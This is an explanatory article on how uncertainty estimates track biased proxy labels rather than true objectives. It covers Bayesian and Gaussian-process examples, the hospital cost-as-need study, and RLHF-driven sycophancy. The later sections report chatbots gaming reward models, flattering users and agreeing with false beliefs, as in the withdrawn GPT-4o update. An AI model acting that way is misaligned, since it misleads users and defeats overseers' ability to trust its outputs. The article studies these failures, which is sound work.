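# Epistemic uncertainty about a proxy versus uncertainty about the true objective

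## What is the difference between uncertainty about a proxy and uncertainty about the true objective?

Many machine learning systems learn from examples that a person, an instrument or another program has labeled with a value, and then predict that value for new examples. These systems can often estimate how uncertain each prediction is, and engineers use the estimate to decide when to trust the system, when to hand a case to a human and where to collect more data. What the estimate means depends on what the labels measure. Engineers usually care about a true objective, such as whether an answer is correct. The label is a measurable proxy for that objective, such as the grade somebody gave the answer.

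Suppose a company hires people to grade a chatbot's answers for correctness, from 0 to 10. The graders are diligent but short of time, and tone sways them. Confident wrong answers average 7 and hesitant right ones average 5. The company trains a model on tens of thousands of these grades, and it learns the graders' habits almost perfectly. For a new confident wrong answer, it predicts an average grade of 7, with a tiny margin of error. The margin is accurate about the graders, since their average for such an answer would be very close to 7, but it doesn't measure whether the answer deserves a 7.

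The numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive text, though the study did not directly compare confident wrong answers with hesitant right ones. In the datasets that *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined, however, raters slightly preferred plain wording to emphatically certain wording, so they don't always favor the more confident answer.

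### The vocabulary of uncertainty

A Bayesian model starts from a probability distribution over whatever is unknown and updates it on the data. People commonly read the variance of the updated distribution, the posterior, as how unsure the model is. An action is "Bayes optimal" if it minimises expected loss under the posterior. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) points out that this notion of optimality is subjective and "says nothing at all about how well our beliefs match reality".

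Researchers usually divide uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the labels, as when a grader gives the same answer a 6 on Monday and a 7 on Tuesday, and more data will not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, which more data or a better model could reduce. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, give the standard formal version in terms of p(y|x), the probability that input x receives label y. Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness of p(y|x) itself, and epistemic uncertainty arises because nobody knows p(y|x) and the model has to estimate it. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds, notes that anyone who knew p(y|x) exactly would have no epistemic uncertainty at x.

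In the company's case, y is a grade, so complete knowledge of how the graders grade counts as zero epistemic uncertainty, even if they grade badly. The gap between proxy and objective is therefore part of the definition and exists before any training.

Much of the practical interest concerns reward models. Developers of language models show raters two answers to the same prompt, record which one they prefer, and train a reward model to give the preferred answer the higher score. They usually assume that answer A beats answer B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. They then use the scores to train another model or to select among its outputs. To estimate epistemic uncertainty, they often train an ensemble of several reward models for the same task and measure how much their scores disagree. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares such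 methods, describes the result as uncertainty about "the true underlying reward". Because the paper counts a prediction as correct when the model scores the preferred answer higher, the "true" reward here is whatever score would reproduce the raters' preferences, which could differ from the true objective.

The difference matters in practice largely because of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people turn it into a target. A chatbot trained hard against the company's grade model will learn to sound sure of itself, and its scores will keep rising while its correctness stalls or falls. This is called overoptimisation. Developers would like to use the uncertainty estimate to limit it, but the estimate can only help with the errors it covers.

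### Three errors in a label

It helps to write a label as a sum:

y = v + b + e

Each label is the sum v + b + e, where v is the value of the true objective, b is the label bias and e is random noise that averages out to zero. Metrologists have long made the same distinction between bias and noise. The JCGM, the international committee that maintains the standard vocabulary of measurement, defines systematic error as the part that stays constant or varies predictably when someone repeats a measurement. Random error varies unpredictably, and the JCGM measures it from the average of infinitely many repeats. That average is v + b, so repetition removes e but leaves b unchanged.

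In the example, suppose the confident wrong answer has v = 2 and b = +5, and the hesitant right one has v = 8 and b = −3, so their expected grades are 7 and 5. If single grades have a standard deviation of 1, the average of a hundred has a standard deviation of only 0.1. A hundred grades for each answer are plenty to establish that the wrong answer gets the higher grade on average, even though its true value is 2 and the right answer's is 8.

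Now let f be the model's prediction. Its distance from the truth splits into two parts:

f − v = [f − (v + b)] + b

The bracketed term is the error from imperfectly learning the labeler's behaviour. Including the noise e in each label, there are three errors, and they behave quite differently.

Aleatoric estimates address noise. Epistemic estimates address imperfect learning, where the model has seen too few labels near this input or has come out of an unlucky training run. They do so only in part: as Jiménez and colleagues show, the usual formulas register how much the predictions vary and miss any error toward which training pushes every version of the model. (They call that error bias, but they mean the model's departure from p(y|x), which is a different thing from the labeler's departure from the truth.)

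Neither kind of estimate addresses label bias. In regression, where the label is a number, the standard decomposition runs

total variance = average of Var(y|x, θ) + variance of E(y|x, θ)

with both the average and the variance taken over θ, the plausible settings of the model's parameters. The first term is the aleatoric estimate and the second the epistemic one. Suppose the graders became still more partial to confidence and gave every confident answer one more point. A flexible model with enough data would raise its predictions by one point, and both terms would stay as they were.

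In a simulation, the experimenter can set each error directly. *ABC-Align* (2026) defines a true reward as a weighted sum of twenty features and adds random noise to the ground-truth preference labels. Separately, it builds a biased teacher whose weights differ from the true ones by an adjustable amount and whose labels have no added noise. As that difference grows, more of the teacher's labels disagree with the truth but they remain perfectly consistent with one another, so a labeler's consistency is not evidence of its accuracy.

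Some label bias shows up in the uncertainty estimate. If one grader favors confident answers and another favors long ones, and the model cannot see who graded what, their differences look like noise and raise the aleatoric estimate. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) works this out for omitted variables in general, including the annotator's identity. The estimate does not reveal bias that graders share and that follows from features the model can see. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes a similar bias that comes from the condition raters are in while they work. It shifts labels in a particular direction, mostly on certain prompts, and raters who work under the same conditions can share it. The paper argues that a reward model is likely to absorb such a shift.

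When labels are yes or no, Gruber and colleagues show that the probability of a "yes" label equals the probability of a true yes, plus the probability of a false yes, minus the probability of a false no. The difference between those two error probabilities takes the place of b in the sum. Even random mistakes therefore produce bias. If graders flip one verdict in ten at random, a type of answer that is correct 90% of the time gets the label "correct" only 82% of the time, and a larger sample does not remove this bias. Random flips pull probabilities toward one half but don't change which of two answers ranks higher, as long as graders are right more often than wrong. Mistakes that favor one answer over the other, like those of the company's graders, can reverse the ranking.

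Gruber and colleagues define epistemic uncertainty as everything that is not aleatoric, which makes ignorance of b epistemic. This definition seems reasonable, but the standard estimators do not compute that quantity, and a reader who assumes they do will be far too reassured by a low estimate. The word "systematic" adds to the confusion. *Machine Learning* (2025) quotes the gloss "epistemic (a.k.a., systematic)" and notes that physicists use these words for their understanding of the physics and the detector, whereas in machine learning epistemic uncertainty usually concerns the model's parameters after training.

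This confusion can affect system design. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures disagreement within an ensemble and among annotators, and uses both to hold back a system that might exploit its reward. The justification is an explicit assumption that some function of the uncertainty bounds the size of the reward's misspecification. That assumption fails in the grading example, where the ensemble agrees, the graders roughly agree, and the confident wrong answer still scores five points too high.

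### Predicting what one sees and inferring what one does not

Steinhardt made the general point earlier in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, a post in the AI Alignment Forum's sequence on value learning. A model can predict observed signals accurately and still infer the wrong values for unobserved variables. Steinhardt considers an input x, an observed outcome y and a latent (unobserved) variable z that links them. For example, a shop might see which drink a customer buys and want to infer how much the customer values each drink. The natural procedure is to fit the model that best predicts purchases and then read z off it. If the model is well-specified, meaning that some setting of its parameters matches the true distribution, this procedure gives the right answer in the limit of unlimited data, under certain technical conditions. Otherwise, z can be wrong however good the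 predictions are.

Steinhardt remarks that calling a variable "the utility function" does not make it one. Suppose people prefer cold drinks on warm days, but the data do not record the temperature. The fitted model might attribute the preference to another variable that tracks the temperature, become less certain about z, or push the values of the drinks closer together so that chance explains more of the purchases. Greater uncertainty about z would at least be a warning, but a model that attributes the preference to the wrong variable can be wrong and still have little uncertainty.

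The company makes this mistake when it treats predicted grades as predictions of correctness. It has in effect assumed y = v + e and left out b. This omission doesn't make its grade predictions less accurate, because a model that perfectly accounted for the graders' biases would predict the same grades.

Steinhardt suggests asking for good predictions across a wide range of hypothetical situations, not only the one the training data came from. He grants that this would not force z to match reality, and that it is unclear how to train for it. The proposal helps the company only if the range includes situations in which somebody looks the answer up. Otherwise, a model could predict grades perfectly across the whole range and still have learned only about grades.

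### Is there anything beyond the labeler's judgment?

All of this assumes that v exists. One can object that for many labels it does not, because a good answer is simply one that people judge to be good, and calling their judgments "biased" means judging them by someone else's taste. This objection is strong for preference data. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) observes that when a unit test or proof checker supplies the reward, a systematic skew indicates a faulty specification, whereas a reward learned from raters is supposed to reflect their preferences, including any skew.

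How far the objection applies depends on the target. If the target is a checkable fact, such as whether a proof is valid or a date is right, the graders' opinion does not determine it, and b is simply their error. The target may instead be a later outcome, such as whether the patient recovers or whether the advice still looks sound after the client has followed it for a year. Graders then assign the label before the outcome occurs, and the two can differ even if nobody made a mistake by the standards of the day.

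The third possible target is the labeler's own judgment with more time and information. It is the one that answers the objection without appealing to an outside standard. A grader who gave the confident answer a 7 might, after ten minutes with a reference book, give it a 2 and consider the 7 a mistake. Here b is the difference between the quick verdict and the considered one, which can matter even to someone who thinks value is nothing but human judgment. Gruber and colleagues allow for this when they describe error as deviation from the truth or, where "truth" is the wrong concept, from what one intended to capture.

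The considered judgment may depend on which facts the grader meets first, and some people never settle on one. This makes v vague, but it does not make b zero. Careful judgment can also be biased. Hosking and colleagues annotated 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate true error rates, and they concede that even these careful ratings are not strictly unbiased.

The gap vanishes in two situations. In the first, the labeler reports the target faithfully, as a correctly specified proof checker does. Then b is zero as a matter of fact, which somebody has to establish. In the second, the designers want the label itself. If a company only wants to know which answers its graders will like, the grade is the objective and b is zero by definition. The JCGM allows something similar when it lets a conventional value serve as the reference for systematic error. In the company's case,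 the model's epistemic uncertainty is the whole uncertainty about the true objective. The company can advertise a chatbot whose answers graders like, but it has no grounds yet for calling those answers correct.

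## Why does more data make a model surer of a biased answer?

The company's grade model has a tiny margin of error because it was trained on tens of thousands of grades, and another ten thousand would make the margin even smaller. We can see why with a much simpler learner that estimates the true value v of a single answer from many graders' labels. Each label is v + b + e, as before, but the learner leaves out b and assumes that the labels scatter around v.

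### One answer and many labels

The learner's prior for v is a normal distribution around 0 with standard deviation t. It assumes that each label follows a normal distribution around v with standard deviation s, which it knows. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the labels. If there are n labels with average ȳ, and one drops every factor that does not involve v, the posterior for v is proportional to

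exp(−v²/2t²) × exp(−n(v − ȳ)²/2s²)

The exponents add up to a quadratic in v, so the posterior is normal as well, and completing the square gives

variance = 1/(1/t² + n/s²)

mean = ȳ × (n/s²)/(1/t² + n/s²)

*Calculating the posterior for the mean of a Normal distribution*, a page of course notes from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, goes through the algebra. The result is easier to grasp in terms of precision, the reciprocal of variance. *Normal-Normal Model*, a textbook chapter, shows that precisions add, so the posterior precision is 1/t² from the prior plus 1/s² for each label.

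Each label adds 1/s² to the precision, whether it is accurate or badly biased. The variance therefore depends on the number of labels but not on their values, and it falls toward zero as n grows. The mean moves from the prior guess toward ȳ, which approaches v + b. With enough labels, the learner is practically certain that the true value is v + b.

Suppose that v = 0, b = 1, t = 2 and s = 1. The prior guess of 0 happens to be exactly right, and the prior is wide enough that a value of 1 would be no surprise either. Averaged over the random noise in the labels, the posterior develops like this:

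| Labels | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation | 95% interval | Contains the true value, 0? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.89 | −0.95 to 2.55 | Yes |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.31 | 0.36 to 1.59 | No |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.80 to 1.19 | No |

The true value first falls outside this average interval at the fifth label. By the hundredth, it is ten standard deviations from the mean, and the learner assigns a probability of about 10⁻²³ to v being 0 or less.

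The result varies with the particular labels drawn. Over many repetitions, the 95% interval would contain the truth 88% of the time with one label, 12% of the time with ten and almost never with a hundred. The same intervals would contain the average grade, v + b, 97%, 95% and 95% of the time, so they are reliable as estimates of how the graders grade on average.

The first label makes the learner more wrong, because it moves a correct guess away from the truth. Later labels reduce the effect of noise, and the average squared error of the posterior mean falls slightly, from 1.28 with one label to 1.05 with ten and 1.00 with a hundred. It can't fall below b², which is 1. The learner's posterior variance, which is the squared error expected under its model, falls much further, from 0.80 to 0.098 to 0.010. The actual error is therefore 1.6 times the expected error with one label and about 100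 times with a hundred.

A tighter prior does not help much. With t = 0.1, the learner starts out nearly certain of the correct value, but the average interval still excludes the truth from the 22nd label onward, because the prior and the labels both add precision and the interval is narrow from the start. The learner's model allows for uncertainty about v but not about b. Hopkins (2025) states the general rule in *A Pragmatic Framework for Bayesian Utility Magnitude-Based Decisions* that a standard posterior covers only sampling uncertainty under the stated model, unless the modeler includes bias parameters with their own priors.

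### Noise averages out and bias does not

More data does correct for random error. Suppose b is zero and the graders are three times as noisy, so that s = 3. The learner now needs nine times as many labels for the same precision, but its intervals are centered on the true value on average, and its estimate converges to that value as labels accumulate. A company can therefore compensate for noisy graders by hiring more of them, but this won't remove a bias that the new graders share.

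*No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) gives two examples of errors in datasets mined from scientific papers. If software misreads a digit while scanning one paper, the values from other papers outweigh the mistake. But if it misreads a unit convention in the same way in every paper that uses it, the mistakes are consistent and shift the consensus toward the wrong value.

Random error averages out here because the label is a number and e has an average of zero. Either condition can fail, as the random flips of yes-or-no verdicts showed. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) also warns that random error in a predictor, as opposed to an outcome, makes a real relationship harder to detect.

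One can put a price on bias by asking how many unbiased labels would be equally accurate. A plain average of n biased labels has an expected squared error of b² + s²/n, and an average of m unbiased ones has s²/m. Setting the two equal gives

m = 1/(b²/s² + 1/n)

which never exceeds s²/b², however large n becomes. In the example, where b and s are both 1, a million biased labels are worth no more than a single unbiased one.

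American election surveys show a similar effect. Meng (2018), in *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)*, estimated that reports of voting preference for Donald Trump from 2.3 million people, about 1% of eligible voters, would be as accurate as a random sample of roughly 400, with a typical error of about two and a half percentage points. In survey data from individual states, the larger a state's electorate, the further the actual vote share tended to fall outside the usual 95% interval. Meng summarizes this as "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". This is an analogy to label bias, not an instance of it, because the error came from who responded and could arise even if every respondent answered accurately. In both cases, though, the average converges on the wrong number while the interval shrinks.

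Even a small bias in preference labels can make a model confident of a biased answer. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* supposes that raters make a fraction f of their comparisons under conditions that shift their probability of preferring the first answer by δ. The overall probability then moves from p₀ to p₀ + fδ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, raters who would otherwise split evenly prefer the first answer 53% of the time. Slightly fewer than 1,100 independent comparisons would typically be enough for a 95% interval to exclude an even split. A reward model trained on them would be justifiably confident that raters prefer the first answer, even though that preference came entirely from their working conditions.

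The paper also gives an example in which raters' judgments are correlated because they work together. With a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 1,000 raters in groups of 200 provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. A model that accounted for this correlation would be less certain, but the shift would still be three percentage points. A model that treated the raters as independent would be overconfident even about what raters prefer. All of these figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured these quantities in real preference data.

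So far the bias b has been constant. In *Stable but Wrong* (2026), Zhang and Li let it drift and get a worse result. Their estimator assumes no bias, so it converges on the truth plus the average bias over time. In their simulations, the error fell briefly and then rose as data accumulated, while the posterior variance kept shrinking. The error also rose under a random-walk drift, and using only a sliding window of recent data did not eliminate it. When they removed the drift, more data reduced the error.

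The learner from the table behaves similarly if its graders start out fair and become more lenient by 0.001 with every label. After a hundred labels the average bias is 0.05, or half a posterior standard deviation. After a thousand it is 0.5, or about sixteen standard deviations. The drift hardly changes the spread of the labels, so a quick look at them wouldn't reveal it.

Zhang and Li found such drift in a population of stars in the Sloan Digital Sky Survey. The stars' average color should stay constant, but the measured average moved steadily from year to year. They could see this because they plotted the color against time and had physical reasons to expect a flat line. Their claim that such drift is impossible to detect from inside the analysis therefore seems too strong for this case. The plot would not have revealed a constant bias, though, because that would also have produced a flat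 line.

### From one answer to many

A useful model must also predict labels for answers that nobody has graded, so it has to use what it learns at some inputs to make predictions at others. A Gaussian process is a Bayesian model that does this and still has exact formulas. It is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. The kernel function k(x, x′) sets the prior covariance between the values at two inputs, which is typically large when the inputs are similar.

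*Regression*, a chapter of Rasmussen and Williams's textbook *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (2006), gives the posterior at a new input x* for a prior with a mean of zero:

mean = k*ᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹y

variance = k(x*, x*) − k*ᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹k*

Here y is the list of labels, K is the matrix of kernel values for every pair of labeled inputs, k* lists the kernel values between x* and each labeled input, and I is the identity matrix. The first term of the variance, k(x*, x*), is the prior variance, and the second term is the reduction due to the labeled examples. When all n labels are for x* itself and k(x*, x*) = t², the variance reduces to the earlier formula, 1/(1/t² + n/s²).

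The labels y appear in the posterior mean but not in the variance. Suppose somebody reverses every label around 5, the midpoint of the company's scale, so that a 9 becomes a 1 and a 2 becomes an 8. The posterior mean, measured from 5, changes sign everywhere, so the model now ranks the worst answers first, but its variance does not change at any input.

Robotics engineers use this property. *Learning a Spatial Field in Minimum Time with a Team of Robots* (2019) points out that anyone who knows where the robots will take measurements can compute the posterior variance everywhere before the robots take any. By the same reasoning, a company using this kind of model could choose which answers to have graded and calculate the model's final uncertainty before hiring any graders, so the graders' competence could not affect that uncertainty.

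The variance mostly measures closeness to labeled examples. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction for users of neural networks, states that, as a general rule, epistemic uncertainty is low where training points are dense and should rise where they are sparse, though estimates from real networks may not follow this rule closely. One consequence, described in *Boundary Variance Inflation Causes Acquisition Bias in Gaussian Processes* (Bånkestad, Jarl and Sjölund, 2026), is that variance tends to be higher near the edge of the permitted range, whatever the function does there, because an input near the edge has neighbors on one side only. Across 10,000 random sets of training points in a square, the point of greatest variance tended to be in a corner.

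The labels' bias spreads by the same route as their precision. Because the mean is a linear function of y, adding a bias to each label changes the prediction by exactly what the model would have predicted had the biases themselves been the labels. Return to the example with a hundred labels at one input, and suppose that v is 0 at every input. Let ρ be the prior correlation between the value at that input and the value at a new one. The posterior at the new input then depends on ρ as follows:

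| Correlation ρ | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.73 |
| 0 | 0 | 2.00 |

The model is most certain where it has learned the most bias. At inputs unrelated to any the graders saw, its predictions return to the prior, which is correct in this example, and its uncertainty is greatest. If the prior were wrong at those inputs, the means would change but the standard deviations would not.

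All of this holds for a fixed kernel and noise level. In practice, engineers often fit both to the labels, and the variance then depends on the label values, as the robotics paper notes. The textbook chapter shows how much the fitted settings can change. Its data come from a function that varies over distances of about 1, with a noise standard deviation of 0.1. When the distance is fixed at 3 and the other settings are fitted, the estimated noise rises to 0.89, because the model can fit quick changes only as noise. When the distance is fixed at 0.3, the estimate drops to 0.00005.

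Fitting therefore makes the variance depend on how smooth and how noisy the labels are. If the graders' bias varied erratically between similar answers, the fitted noise would probably rise and the error bars would widen. A bias that increases steadily with how confident an answer sounds need not widen them. Reversing the sign of every label still leaves the variance unchanged. The usual fitting criterion is the marginal likelihood, the probability that the model assigned to the labels in advance. With a prior mean of zero, it depends on the labels only through yᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹y, which is the same for y and −y, so the fitted settings and the variance are the same too.

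### When the model of the data is wrong

Statisticians have long studied a related problem, the misspecified models Steinhardt warned about. White, Bandy and Portone (2026) illustrate it in *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties* by using Bayesian inference to fit a straight line to noisy data generated from a sine curve, with 15, 50 and then 250 observations. The 95% band around the line gets narrower each time, although no straight line matches the curve.

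Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that, under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates on a particular set of parameter values as data grow. This set contains only the true value if the model is correct, but it can contain several values if the model is incorrect, and the posterior then need not converge to any one of them. Suppose a model allows a coin to land heads either a quarter or three quarters of the time, while the coin is actually fair. The two options fit equally well in the long run. After 10,000 tosses, however, the numbers of heads and tails will typically differ by about a hundred, which gives odds of 3¹⁰⁰ to 1 in favor of one wrong option. Given enough further tosses, the odds will favor the other wrong option just as strongly.

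More often there is a single best fit. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, showed that under suitable regularity conditions the posterior then approaches a normal distribution that narrows around that fit as data accumulate. The best fit is the available distribution with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true one, which means it gives fresh data the highest log-probability on average. Their earlier paper, *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, gives conditions for similar concentration in much more flexible models. However, Bochkina (2022), in *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models*, reviews simulations in which the posterior concentrated on a mixture of the available distributions rather than on the best single one.

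Kleijn and van der Vaart's theorem also shows that the posterior's intervals can be too narrow or too wide, even as statements about the best fit. In the paper's example, a model assumes that data have a variance of 1 when the true variance is σ². The posterior concentrates on the correct mean, but its intervals are too narrow by a factor of σ if σ is greater than 1. A nominal 95% interval contains the mean only 67% of the time when σ = 2, and more than 99.9% of the time when σ = 0.5.

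These theorems don't cover the biased graders in the worked example, although the posterior concentrates on the wrong value there too. The learner assumes that the labels follow a normal distribution with a fixed mean and standard deviation s, and they do. The ordinary theorem for correct models therefore applies, and the intervals cover the average grade about as often as they should. The error comes afterward, when somebody reads the average grade as the answer's true value.

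The two problems also need different fixes. A modeler who has fitted a line to a sine curve can switch to a more flexible curve, and White and colleagues note that lopsided residuals can reveal the need for one. A more flexible model of the company's grades will reproduce the graders' bias more faithfully. Correcting the width of the intervals does not help either. Suppose the graders' noise in the example has a standard deviation of 2, but the learner assumed 1. After a hundred labels, the corrected interval would run from about 0.6 to 1.4. It would have the right coverage for the average grade but would still exclude the true value of 0.

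The learner can still fairly be called misspecified in its beliefs about v and y together, since it leaves out b. Bochkina usefully distinguishes the parameter that fits best from the parameter of interest. In machine learning, Bochkina notes, people often choose the model so that the two coincide by construction. For the company, they coincide only if the graders are unbiased. The company's model could also predict the grades poorly when the grades themselves are poor measures of correctness. Better modeling of the grades would then fix only the poor predictions.

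## Where have plentiful labels been found to be systematically wrong?

The company in the example can only learn how biased its grades are by comparing them with a closer measure of correctness, such as a careful check against reference books. Researchers have made such comparisons for hospital software, chatbots and models that learn from other models, and have found two kinds of problem. Some labels are very inaccurate across the ordinary range of cases, and a model that learns them faithfully reproduces their errors. Other labels are only slightly biased on average, but training a system to score well on them makes it increasingly produce the outputs they overrate.

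### Medical spending as a proxy for medical need

Many American health systems run programs that give patients with complex needs extra attention from nurses and doctors. Places are scarce, so the health systems use commercial software to decide who should get one. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one widely used product. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people a year.

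The true objective was a patient's need for care, and the proxy was the patient's total medical spending in a year. The software predicted spending from the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs. It did not use race. At the hospital in the study, patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified for the program automatically, and doctors considered enrolling those above the 55th.

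The researchers had the software's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, and medical records that showed how ill the patients turned out to be. They first compared the scores with spending. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The differences are only 3% and 4%, so the software was well calibrated for spending in both groups.

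The score was not well calibrated for illness. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anemia than White patients with the same score. The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until patients near the threshold were equally ill in both groups. In the simulation, the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

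The bias comes from using cost as the label. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients generated $1,801 less in spending per year on average. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, discrimination and mistrust of the health system all contribute, though their data can't separate these causes. Whatever the causes, they conclude that "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health".

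More spending records would not have corrected the bias, because they would only have made predictions of future spending more precise, including the lower spending on Black patients. After the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on its own national data from 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores.

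A different label did help. The researchers trained three new models on the same patients and the same kinds of inputs, changing only what the models had to predict. They then looked at the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest:

| Label | Share of all spending | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
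| Avoidable spending (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first row to the last, even though each model predicts the other models' targets reasonably well. Someone comparing only the models' overall accuracy could therefore miss how much the choice of label matters. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a label that combined health with spending, which reduced the 48,772 excess conditions to 7,758, a drop of 84%.

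Doctors had extra information about each patient but mostly followed the score, so their review corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within groups with similar scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health from the same groups would have raised the share to 26.9%.

Recorded conditions are also a proxy, but this probably makes the study's estimate too low. Black patients in the sample made fewer outpatient visits, so doctors may have missed more of their illnesses. A stronger objection to the study is that the programs exist partly to save money. If a health system cared only about future spending, the label would be the objective and would have no bias. But the software's stated purpose was to find patients with complex health needs, and by that standard the labels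 were biased before anyone trained a model. Nobody was optimising patients to raise their scores, so this is a case of label bias alone.

### Raters who prefer agreement

Chatbots are different because their developers do optimise for the score, by training the chatbot against a reward model. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). One common result is sycophancy, the tendency to endorse what a user believes even when it is false. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* shows when the raters are responsible for sycophancy and how optimisation makes it worse.

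Suppose a user states a false belief, and the chatbot can agree with it or correct it. For each pair of an agreeing and a correcting answer, let p be the probability that raters prefer the agreeing one. The paper measures the raters' bias by the average log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), over all such pairs. If the raters' preferences fit the σ formula that reward models usually assume, this average is how much higher a reward model trained on unlimited labels would score agreeing answers, on average, than correcting ones. More comparisons from the same raters therefore can't remove the bias.

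The second step is optimization, in which developers usually reward the chatbot for high scores and penalize it for departing too far from its original behavior. The ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is the strength of optimization, then rescales the results to add up to one. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* shows that agreement with false beliefs increases exactly when answers that agree with them have a higher average value of e^(βr) than answers that correct them.

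Even a slight bias in the labels can greatly change the chatbot's behavior. Suppose raters prefer any agreeing answer to any correcting one 53% of the time. Agreeing answers then score higher by ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12. A chatbot that originally agreed with false beliefs 30% of the time would do so 59% of the time at β = 10 and 99% of the time at β = 50.

Developers can also use a reward model without training the chatbot further, by sampling several answers and keeping the one with the highest score. This method, called best-of-N, depends only on how the answers rank, so a small score difference has the same effect as a large one. In the example, it would return an agreeing answer whenever at least one sample agreed, which happens 97% of the time with ten samples. Real scores overlap and also depend on accuracy, so the effect should be weaker in practice. It would also be small if the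 original chatbot almost never endorses the false belief.

Knowing which answer most raters prefer is not enough to predict how optimisation will change agreement. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers are tactful and beat corrections 60% of the time, while the rest are groveling and beat them only 1% of the time. Raters then prefer agreement in 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds is −0.09, so agreeing answers have a lower average score than corrections. Very light optimisation would slightly reduce agreement. At β = 1, however, agreement would increase, because the chatbot would shift toward the tactful agreeing answers, which have the highest scores. A developer who checked only the average scores would wrongly expect agreement to fall.

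The paper also tests public reward models on factual questions, modified so that a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the chatbot's reply. For each prompt, it compares 64 answers generated under instructions to support the user with 64 generated under instructions to be accurate. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the answers meant to support the user received the higher average score. The share was similar for three reward models ranging from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, so using a larger model did not solve the problem.

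The researchers then applied best-of-N to answers from a separate chatbot. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward model favored agreement and fell on the rest. This is good evidence that optimisation amplifies whatever the reward model favors, which on most prompts was the truth.

The evidence that the tilt comes from the raters is weaker. The experiment compared the reward models' scores with the facts but did not examine the labels those models learned from, so imperfect learning could explain some of the tilt. The instructions may also have changed the style of the answers, and the paper acknowledges that the reward models may have responded to an encouraging tone. It does cite an analysis of human preferences by Sharma and colleagues (2024), which found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness.

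### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI ran into the same problem with ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On April 25, 2025, the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind the chatbot. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

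OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's view of why a model update was sycophantic. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. These ratings are a proxy for whether an answer is good for the user, and they can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". On this account, training had started to give more weight to users' ratings, which were no more biased than before.

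OpenAI's standard evaluations of the new version generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It gave more weight to the positive results and released the new version, a decision it has since called wrong.

The trial of the GPT-4o update could not have checked the thumbs-up ratings very well, because it relied on the same kind of judgment. If users like being agreed with, a trial with a hundred times as many users would have shown with ten times the precision that they liked the update. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes OpenAI's first statement, in which the company admitted that it had focused "too much on short-term feedback" and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Collecting many more ratings seconds after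 an answer would not have measured those changes.

OpenAI's account is useful because it comes from a real product, but it is not an experiment. The company changed several things at once, including how the chatbot used its memory of past conversations, and published no figures showing how much the ratings contributed. It called its explanation an early assessment.

### Evaluators who are harder to satisfy than to mislead

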